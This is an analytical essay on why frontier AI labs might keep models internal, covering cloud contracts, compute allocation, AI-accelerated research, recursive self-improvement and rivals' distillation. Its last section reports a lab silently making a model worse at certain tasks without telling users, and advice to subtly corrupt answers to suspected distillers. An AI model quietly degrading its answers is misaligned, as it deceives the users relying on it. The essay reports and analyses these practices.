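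The companies weakened the AGI clause in October 2025. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI, and an independent panel would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Confirmation would still have ended Azure's exclusive right to the API, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

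OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

OpenAI's products must still "ship first on Azure", unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. This is the closest the published terms come to requiring OpenAI to supply a product, but it only sets the order in which cloud companies receive one, so it does not apply to a model OpenAI keeps internal. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with Amazon makes AWS the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents, but as Foley describes it, the agreement does not commit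 OpenAI to offering every model on AWS.

### Microsoft's rights to unreleased models

The October 2025 terms covered models that OpenAI had not released. They gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's research IP until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example.

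The April 2026 announcements by OpenAI and Microsoft mention a licence to "models and products" through 2032, but not research IP. Since the companies described the change as an amendment, the research rights probably continue. It is less clear whether confirmation of AGI could still end them early. Willison's reading of the April wording is persuasive for the payments mentioned there, but the wording doesn't cover research.

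A right to a model doesn't by itself let Microsoft make OpenAI release it. OpenAI could give Microsoft's staff access to an internal model and offer it to nobody else, which would be restricted access. Microsoft might have more power if it could sell such a model to its own customers, but it's unclear from the published terms whether it can. eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal* reports the chief executive's plan to "fully exploit" access to OpenAI's frontier models and agent products, but not whether Microsoft could sell models that OpenAI means to keep internal.

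Microsoft's access makes keeping a model internal less useful to OpenAI, because Microsoft also builds its own AI and the October terms let it pursue AGI without OpenAI. Take again a model with an *S* of $2 billion and an *L* of $2.5 billion, and suppose $1 billion of that loss would come from Microsoft learning from the model. If Microsoft can study the model even when it is kept internal, releasing it adds only the other $1.5 billion of losses. That is less than *S*, so OpenAI should release it.

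The revenue share has the opposite effect. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts it at 20%. If customers would pay $5 billion for the model and serving them would cost $3 billion, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $1 billion, reducing *S* from $2 billion to $1 billion. That is less than the remaining loss of $1.5 billion, so OpenAI would do better to keep the model internal. Once OpenAI's payments reach the agreed total, the revenue share stops and *S* returns to $2 billion.

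Microsoft's research rights end before its rights to released models, which could give OpenAI another reason to keep models internal. The October terms generally exclude model weights from research IP, but they seem to make an exception for internal-only models. If so, Microsoft would lose access in 2031 to a model that OpenAI had kept internal, but could use a released model through 2032. Between those dates, OpenAI could deny Microsoft its best model only by not releasing it. The full contract may prevent this.

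Microsoft would still have good reasons to want OpenAI's models on sale. It owned roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, so it gains as a shareholder when OpenAI's business grows. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports that Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI brought in about $10 billion in one quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Some of that depends on OpenAI's sales, but Microsoft also earns money when OpenAI rents Azure for research.

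### Whether a cloud company could force a release

The published terms don't give any cloud company the power to force a release. Anthropic's conduct also suggests that it has no general duty to release its models. In April 2026, the month it signed the $110 billion agreement with Amazon, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In November, it paused the general release of new frontier models while its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft were in force. The agreements may not require Anthropic to release these models, or they may make an exception for safety. A partner could also have agreed to the restriction, perhaps in return for its own access.

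The most relevant contracts may not be public. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits Anthropic published with its prospectus includes financing agreements, a chip lease, office leases and pay plans, but no contract for supplying models to a marketplace. Such contracts probably exist, since Zinner mentions payments that Amazon owes Anthropic under "certain commercial agreements". They could require Anthropic to supply each new model within a fixed time of its general release, or even give a partner early access. A duty to release every model would be much more unusual, because it would stop the lab from holding back one it considered unsafe.

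The cloud companies can't use their shares in Anthropic to force a release either. Anthropic has issued its partners mainly non-voting stock, and its agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each company can waive its own cap.

When a lab wants more chips or a discount, its cloud company could press it to promise early access to its models in return. The FTC's staff noted that contracts and the technical work involved can make it difficult to switch cloud companies. Anthropic has reduced this risk by buying from several suppliers.

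The cloud companies depend on the labs too. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders early in 2026. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of AWS's backlog. If a cloud company punished a lab by cutting off its compute or refusing to sell its models, the lab would be less able to pay for those orders.

### Google as both lab and cloud company

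Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google DeepMind now develops the Gemini models. Google also designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud. It therefore doesn't need to negotiate with a cloud partner over whether to release a Gemini model, and no such partner has a claim on the models it keeps internal.

Google has more to lose from withholding a model than an independent lab does, because it owns both the lab and the cloud company. Suppose a customer pays $100 for access to a model through a marketplace, and the cloud company keeps $15 and passes $85 to the lab. An independent lab that withholds the model loses the $85, less the cost of serving the customer, but can ignore the cloud company's loss of $15. Google would lose both amounts, less its costs.

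Google would also recover some of the loss, because Google Cloud sells Anthropic's models as well. If the customer chose Claude on Google Cloud, Google would still earn the $15, and it might earn more by renting Anthropic the chips to run it. Its shares in Anthropic would benefit too. Google's loss from keeping a Gemini model internal therefore depends on how many of its customers would stay on its cloud rather than leave for Azure or AWS. Anthropic has no similar protection when a customer leaves Claude for Gemini.

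## Computing power for customers or for research

A cloud contract may require a lab to pay for compute, but the lab usually decides how to use it. Chips used to serve customers can't also be used to test a new training method or run an AI agent for research, and that lost research is the main economic reason for a lab to hold a model back.

### How a lab should split its compute

A lab gets the most from its compute when the last unit it gives to customers earns as much as the last unit it gives to research. If the last unit given to customers would earn more in research, the lab gains by moving it there. Each additional unit given to either use earns less than the one before, because a lab serves its best-paying customers and runs its most promising experiments first.

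Suppose a lab has seven clusters of chips. The table gives what each additional cluster would earn in a year, in billions of dollars.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customers** | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Research** | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The lab should give three clusters to customers and four to research. The last cluster then earns $6 billion in either use, and the total is $58 billion. Using all seven for research would earn only $44 billion, even though the first research cluster is worth more than any other.

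Suppose better AI doubles every figure in the research row. The best split then shifts only one cluster from customers to research, leaving two for customers and five for research. Research would have to become more than five times as valuable before the lab should stop serving customers altogether, because only then would the seventh research cluster be worth more than the $10 billion from its best customers.

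A lab can calculate the value of using its computing power for customers from its accounts, but it has to guess the value of using it for research, so two labs with the same chips and customers could reasonably divide their computing power very differently.

### Selling compute now to buy more later

The table leaves out time. A lab can spend its revenue from customers on more compute, and later do more research than it gave up. Suppose one unit of compute sold now pays for *k* units a year later, and research done a year later is worth a fraction *d* of the same research done now. Selling the unit is then worth as much as using *k* × *d* units for research now, so selling is better for research when *k* × *d* is greater than 1.

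If *k* is 2.5 and *d* is 0.5, the result is 1.25, and the lab gains by selling. If *d* is 0.3, the result is 0.75, and the lab should use the compute for research now. The two choices are equally good when *d* is 0.4.

Faster AI-driven research lowers *d* because its benefits compound. A better training method found in January produces a better model, which helps with research for the rest of the year. If one unit of research now is worth two units next year, *d* is 0.5. If it is worth 3.3 units, *d* is 0.3. A lab should therefore sell as long as sales increase its compute budget faster than its research compounds. Fear of being beaten by a competitor also lowers *d*. But next year's AI may get more out of each experiment, which raises *d* if the lab would have that AI anyway.

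Both numbers change as the lab shifts compute. When it sells more, each additional sale brings in less and displaces better experiments. It should stop increasing sales when *k* × *d* falls to 1.

### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

Anthropic spent $12.1 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 20% of it on serving customers and 80% on development, which includes training the next models and running experiments. If it had stopped serving customers, it could have increased its development compute by about a quarter at most, but it would have given up all its revenue, which was more than its total compute spending.

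The same accounts allow a rough check on *k*. Forlini calculated that Anthropic took in a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. That ratio underestimates *k*, because most of the compute was for development and brought in no sales that quarter. Each dollar spent on serving customers in the first half of the year brought in about $6.80.

But $6.80 is an average, and *k* depends on the last unit sold, which brings in less because a lab has to lower its prices or accept less valuable work to sell more. Suppose the last dollar of compute brings in $3.50, and cloud companies' fees and other selling costs take $1 of that. If compute prices stayed the same, the remaining $2.50 would buy 2.5 times as much compute a year later, so *k* would be 2.5. That value is plausible, though the true figure could be well above or below it.

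Rising chip prices would reduce *k*. In spring 2026, Todd thought compute prices might be trending up (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). If they rose by 25% in a year, *k* would fall from 2.5 to 2, and with *d* at 0.5 the lab would gain nothing by selling the last unit.

Money is also of little use to a lab if nobody has chips to sell. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own needs first. A lab that already has plenty of cash, as Anthropic does, may be limited more by the supply of chips than by money. Extra sales would then buy it little extra compute within a year, and the case for selling would be weaker than it looks from the accounts.

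Computing power can move between uses quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its new model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, computing power for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. (Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.) Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. If chips no longer served customers, researchers would probably also find uses for them, although the new experiments might be less valuable than those already running.

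### How much AI speeds up research

A lower *d* strengthens the case for keeping compute for research, and *d* depends on how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that early-2025 models had slowed experienced software developers down, while newer data suggested a speed-up.

By July, researchers were reporting large productivity gains. METR (2026) cited self-reported gains of about fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview and about twofold in one of its own studies, but warned that both figures should be treated with great caution. Anthropic had also reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code to its software as before. Research does not necessarily increase as much as code, because someone still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

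Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, thought the eightfold figure was still informative. If tasks other than coding took half of a researcher's time and nothing could speed them up or replace them, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. Since the increase was much larger, Kwa argued that coding agents alone probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive. His colleagues at METR disagreed about the assumptions, and the argument is weaker if researchers now write a lot of code they would not have bothered with before.

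OpenAI's September figures also measure activity better than results. Its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and experiments per researcher reached a record in August. Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that running time does not measure useful research, and that OpenAI's compute had also grown. People had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

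The most direct evidence on the pace of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

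*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other labs' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to less well-defined work.

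The blogger nostalgebraist suggested a different cause in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found in April that reasoning models were behind an acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability.

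METR may have had good evidence against this explanation, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with the faster pace. The faster pace itself is fairly well supported, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on how much of it AI caused.

### From faster progress to a research multiplier

The research multiplier is how many times faster a lab's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. Training compute also contributes to overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress takes a research multiplier of more than 2. If algorithms and compute each used to contribute half of progress, the multiplier would have to be 3.

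Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, settled on a research multiplier of about 2 to 3. She then asked how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. In her simple model, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of experiment compute times the square root of labour, which includes work by both people and AI agents. With the same compute, labour has to rise fourfold to double the speed of research and ninefold to triple it.

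Cotra's range for the speed-up in labour is therefore about 4 to 9 times. She raised her guess to about 10 because researchers make the easy discoveries first and need more work for each later one. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since staff reports are unreliable and Cotra's result depends heavily on the square-root assumption.

Even a multiplier of 3 does not determine *d*. A lab whose research has become three times as fast could stay at that speed, and an experiment next year might then be worth nearly as much as one today. *d* falls sharply only if research done now makes later research faster still. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) placed METR's doubling several months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. He also reported that METR had found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns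 that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence of a much sharper change. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's pretraining loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that labs should use pretraining loss to compare their progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before.

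Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The results covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that AI made OpenAI's research seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offered an explanation that does not depend on AI speeding up research. According to the post, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used compute it had not yet used for pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from that time, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research.

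The earlier figures fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Even a return to ordinary progress would look like a large acceleration after such a slow period.

Better training data could also lower the loss. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. This doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because their models were far smaller than OpenAI's and AI may have helped prepare OpenAI's data.

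Some of the change might come from the measurement itself. OpenAI's test sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted that it was. He also mentioned a concern about how models divide text into pieces, which changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But that was long before February 2026, so it can't explain why loss started falling faster then.

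Pretraining loss also doesn't capture progress from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) emphasised this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's loss curve. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

How a lab should use its compute depends on what caused the gain, and the published loss figures are consistent with two explanations. If OpenAI was applying stored-up ideas, the gain will run out, and *d* need not be low. If AI found most of the improvements and each better model finds more, research next year will be worth much less than research now.

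### "Closing the loop"

Anthropic hopes for progress that compounds. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. In this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, a model helps design better training methods, the lab uses them to build a stronger model, and that model does more of the next round of research. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

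Cotra reports that Anthropic later added that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for research dramatically accelerated by AI. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

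Anthropic can sell its best model while also using it to develop better ones, even with its planned 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This research takes a lot of compute, which sales help pay for.

The balance could change quickly near the end of the process. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which each speed-up brings on the next, reaches superintelligence within a year. A lab that believed this would see little use in compute that arrived a year later, and *d* would be close to zero, so it would want every available chip for research now. But if it stopped selling and turned out to be wrong, it would have less money for compute and might have lost customers to rivals.

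### If experiments are the bottleneck

Some researchers object that AI agents can't speed up research much if there is too little compute to test their ideas. Suppose a lab has chips for ten experiments a day, and agents increase the number of good proposals from ten to forty. The lab can still run only ten experiments a day. If every discovery needs an experiment, choosing better among the proposals would help a little, but the research multiplier would stay close to 1.

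If this objection is right, the model is less valuable to the lab's researchers, but chips are more valuable. In Cotra's square-root model, four times as much labour doubles both the speed of research and the value of one more unit of experiment compute. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as it removes other limits. A lab that is short of compute for experiments may therefore have less reason to keep a model internal to speed up research, but more reason to serve fewer customers and free up chips for experiments.

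Anthropic would still have gained only modestly from serving no customers. In the same square-root model, a quarter more compute for experiments makes research about 12% faster. Even if research speed rose in proportion to compute, Anthropic would have given up all its revenue for research that was 25% faster.

Another objection is that researchers may need only a small share of a lab's compute to run the model itself. In August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top 10% used more than $7,000. If a lab has 2,000 researchers who use an average of $2,000 a day each, their use comes to about $1.5 billion a year at customer prices. If customers pay $6.80 for each dollar of compute, as Anthropic's did on average, the lab's own cost is about $215 million. Mink cites OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20%, which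 brings the total to about $260 million, or 1% of Anthropic's yearly compute spending at its rate in the first half of 2026.

At that level, agents would hardly compete with customers for chips, although the experiments they start would need many more chips than the agents themselves. The agents' share of compute spending could rise fast. OpenAI reported that median use of its coding agents in the research department was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. Another increase of that size would raise the cost in the example to more than half of Anthropic's compute spending, and agents would then compete directly with customers for chips.

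### Raising prices instead of withholding the model

Even a severe shortage of chips does not by itself justify keeping a model internal. If a dollar of compute is worth $4 to research, the lab can release the model at a price that brings in more than $4 per dollar of compute after selling costs. Few customers might pay that much, but each one who did would bring in more than the value of the research displaced. The lab could also limit how much each customer uses.

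Withholding only the newest model may not free many chips, because customers can keep using older models. The lab should compare how much each model earns per dollar of compute. Suppose an older model earns $5, and a much larger new one earns only $3 because it is expensive to run and most customers don't need the extra ability. If research is worth $4 per dollar of compute, the lab should sell the older model and keep the new one internal. If engineers halved the cost of running the new model, it would earn $6, and the lab should release it.

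OpenAI put Astra on sale even though it considered compute a limit on its research. Its researchers were running experiments with Astra-class models in July and early August. On September 3, OpenAI announced the model as GPT-6 Astra. It gave selected organisations access first and planned to add paying users and API customers within days.

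## What rivals gain from a released model

A high enough price can compensate a lab for the chips its customers use, but it may not make up for what rivals learn from the model. Rivals can buy access and train their own models on its answers or use it for research. Even if they never use it, they can see from its success what is possible. If this brings them closer to the leader, the lab with the strongest model at the time, the leader will earn less from later sales. That lost income is part of *L*, the loss caused by the release.

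### How followers learn from a model

In distillation, a lab trying to catch up sends questions or tasks to a stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes an early case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

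A smaller model trained on a stronger model's output matches it more closely on some tasks than on others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with Qwen models trained on its output. The largest scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. The smallest scored 33.8% on the science questions, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

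Epoch AI tentatively concluded from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. A tenfold cut would matter because in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as its Chinese competitors MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

The data costs very little. Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, so 4 billion would cost $200,000. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $5 million at that price. A lab could not raise its prices enough to stop this without losing its ordinary customers.

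A follower can also use the model as a researcher or programmer. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI), says that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write, analyse and improve its own software. This costs much more than distillation. At the rate assumed earlier for a lab with 2,000 researchers, a follower would pay about $1.5 billion a year, so the leader would at least earn something from helping it.

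Once one lab shows that something is possible, its rivals don't have to prove it themselves. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because labs put more effort into a method once they know that someone has made it work. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. On one measure of accuracy, the team's version scored 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for the original.

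Even if a lab keeps a model internal, rivals learn what to aim for from what the lab says about it, such as benchmark scores or a mathematical proof published to impress investors.

### Whitfill's argument

The economics researcher Parker Whitfill has questioned the idea that a lab can gain a lasting lead by using AI to improve AI. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then sells access to GPT-8. A rival can use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having developed GPT-7 or GPT-8. If each of those cost OpenAI $10 billion to develop, the rival avoids $20 billion in costs and pays only for access to GPT-8 and its own work on GPT-9. Whitfill thinks the rival could even overtake OpenAI.

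Rivals do save on costs, but they would find it harder to overtake OpenAI. OpenAI could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 too, and its staff would probably have had GPT-8 for months before customers did. A rival would also need enough compute to test the ideas GPT-8 generates and train the new model. Epoch AI points out that even if rivals could copy a leader's methods immediately, they would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Whitfill's argument therefore applies best to rivals with about as much compute as the leader, such as the other large American labs.

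Whitfill asked whether anyone had explained how a lab could use legal or technical means to stop its model from helping competitors. One respondent expected labs to use their best models internally and release something else, such as a much weaker general model, a strong model for a narrow range of work, or products made with AI.

Customers might still see steady progress. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, one reader asked how labs could keep their revenue growing without releasing better models. Another suggested that labs could keep improving the smaller, distilled models they sold. The essay's author thought it plausible that models like Claude Mythos Preview would be the last generation on general sale, and put the chance at about 10% in a later comment.

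### A two-period example

Suppose rivals sell a model of quality 100 and the leader has one of quality 130. In each period, the leader earns the difference in quality between its best released model and its rivals' model.

If the leader releases the 130 model immediately, it earns 30 in the first period. In the second period, it earns 130 minus the level its rivals have reached. If they reach 120, it earns 10, for a total of 40.

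The leader could instead release a weakened version of quality 110 in the first period, earning 10, and the full model in the second. Rivals learn less from the weaker version, so suppose they reach only 105. The leader then earns 25, for a total of 35. Releasing the full model immediately earns more only if rivals reach less than 125, because at 125 the leader would earn 30 and then 5, also 35.

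Releasing the weaker version gives up 20 in the first period. This is worthwhile only if it leaves rivals more than 20 points lower in the second period than full release would. Progress that rivals would make without any help doesn't count, because it reduces the leader's income in either case.

The answer changes if the second period matters more than the first, for example because the market has grown. The table shows the leader's total if rivals reach 120 when the leader fully releases its model, 105 when it releases the weaker version, and 103 when it keeps its model internal for the first period.

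| | Second period counts equally | Counts three times as much | Counts six times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full release at once** | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| **110 version first** | 35 | 85 | 160 |
| **Internal at first** | 27 | 81 | 162 |

If both periods count equally, full release is best. If the second period counts three times as much as the first, releasing the weaker version is best. If it counts six times as much, keeping the model internal is slightly better than releasing the weaker version. Such weights may be reasonable in this industry, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. But Anthropic got that growth by selling its models, so a lab that withholds its own can't assume it will grow as fast.

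A lead of 10 may also earn much less than a third of what a lead of 30 earns. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, the technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers, a 1 to 2% difference wasn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. If customers pay nothing extra for a lead of 10 or less, then over two equal periods, releasing the weaker version earns nothing in the first and 25 in the second. Full release earns 30 in the first period, so it earns more in total even if rivals then catch up completely.

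### How much distillation has helped

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had tried to distil their models. Lawfare reported that, by Anthropic's figures, the attempts on Claude involved 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also reported an attack on Google's Gemini that involved 100,000 queries.

In a September advisory, the US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the current name of Zhipu AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the "core" of the companies' development strategy. They also dismissed DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million as misleading, because it left out the true cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained through distillation.

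The advisory is better evidence that distillation happened than of how much it helped. The agencies inferred distillation's importance from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

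According to the advisory, Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 less than two months later, with scores that rivalled Fable 5's on important benchmarks. If the advisory is right, competitors can use a new model very quickly. But Moonshot had probably finished most of Kimi K3's training by June, so Fable 5's answers can't explain everything Kimi K3 could do.

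People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since the US government wants to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their work. Epoch AI's estimate that distillation reduces compute several-fold falls between the two views, because a saving that large is valuable but doesn't replace a lab's own research.

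Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on sale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a closed model matched its score on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, it had matched Claude Fable 5.1, a fully released model, in 64 days. But Anthropic had its next model ready and regained a clear lead five days later by releasing Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to Kimi's 337.

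A leading lab deciding what to release would want to know how far behind Moonshot would have been without access to American models. This can't be worked out from Moonshot's lag, which also reflects the company's own progress. Amazon, which the agencies do not accuse of distillation, has a longer lag. That is consistent with distillation having a large effect, but the two companies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

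The true lag is probably longer than three months. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One possible reason is that distilled models learn the skills that well-known tests measure and do worse on other work.

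Leaders also learn from followers. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. Open-weight models are easy to study, so a leader can recover some of what it loses to followers, though it has less to learn from a weaker model.

### Defences and their limits

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' output to develop competing models, and a lab can close the accounts of customers who break its terms. But distillation is not illegal in itself, and terms of use mostly restrain companies that care about their contracts. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, but the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments.

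Labs can also check who their customers are and look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage. According to the advisory, Chinese companies get around these checks through intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. They spread requests over several suppliers, switch automatically when one blocks them, and share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. A single lab sees only part of this traffic, so the agencies want labs and cloud companies to share what they find. Fudan University describes such an arrangement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

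Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning, because the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes out are useful training data. Sunny Cheung, who studied Chinese military papers on distillation, told Reuters, according to TechRadar, that it is fairly easy to get a model to produce the right output but much harder to teach it the reasoning behind the answer. OpenAI does not show users the full reasoning, and Anthropic has blocked attempts to extract even the summarised reasoning of its Fable models.

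Hiding a model's reasoning steps slows followers down, but they can still collect the final answers, ask for explanations, or have their own model work out the steps through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes compute, so hiding the steps hurts followers most when they are short of chips. It also hurts honest customers, who can't inspect the steps to see where an answer went wrong.

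The agencies also advise labs to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful. A lab that wrongly suspects a customer gives that customer worse answers without warning. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies test the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures.

Anthropic tried to hinder rivals from using Fable 5 for their own research by making the model less effective at certain tasks without notifying users. The model's documentation, quoted by Willison (2026), gave designing AI chips and building systems to train frontier models as examples. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* pointed out that Anthropic's launch announcement listed its other safeguards but left this one out.

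After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, according to Willison. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer the blocked requests. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic kept a narrow version of the restriction that covers training infrastructure, chip design and software for certain unusual chips.

This partly answers Whitfill's question. A lab can sell a strong model that it has deliberately made weak at building competing models, which is close to the narrower release suggested in reply to him. But most AI research consists of ordinary programming and data analysis, and a lab can't block those without losing its best customers. A determined rival could also split a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless. The restriction can also obstruct outsiders whose work the lab may want. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee wrote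 that if Fable's safeguards always applied to METR, they would badly damage its ability to measure how well models do AI research.

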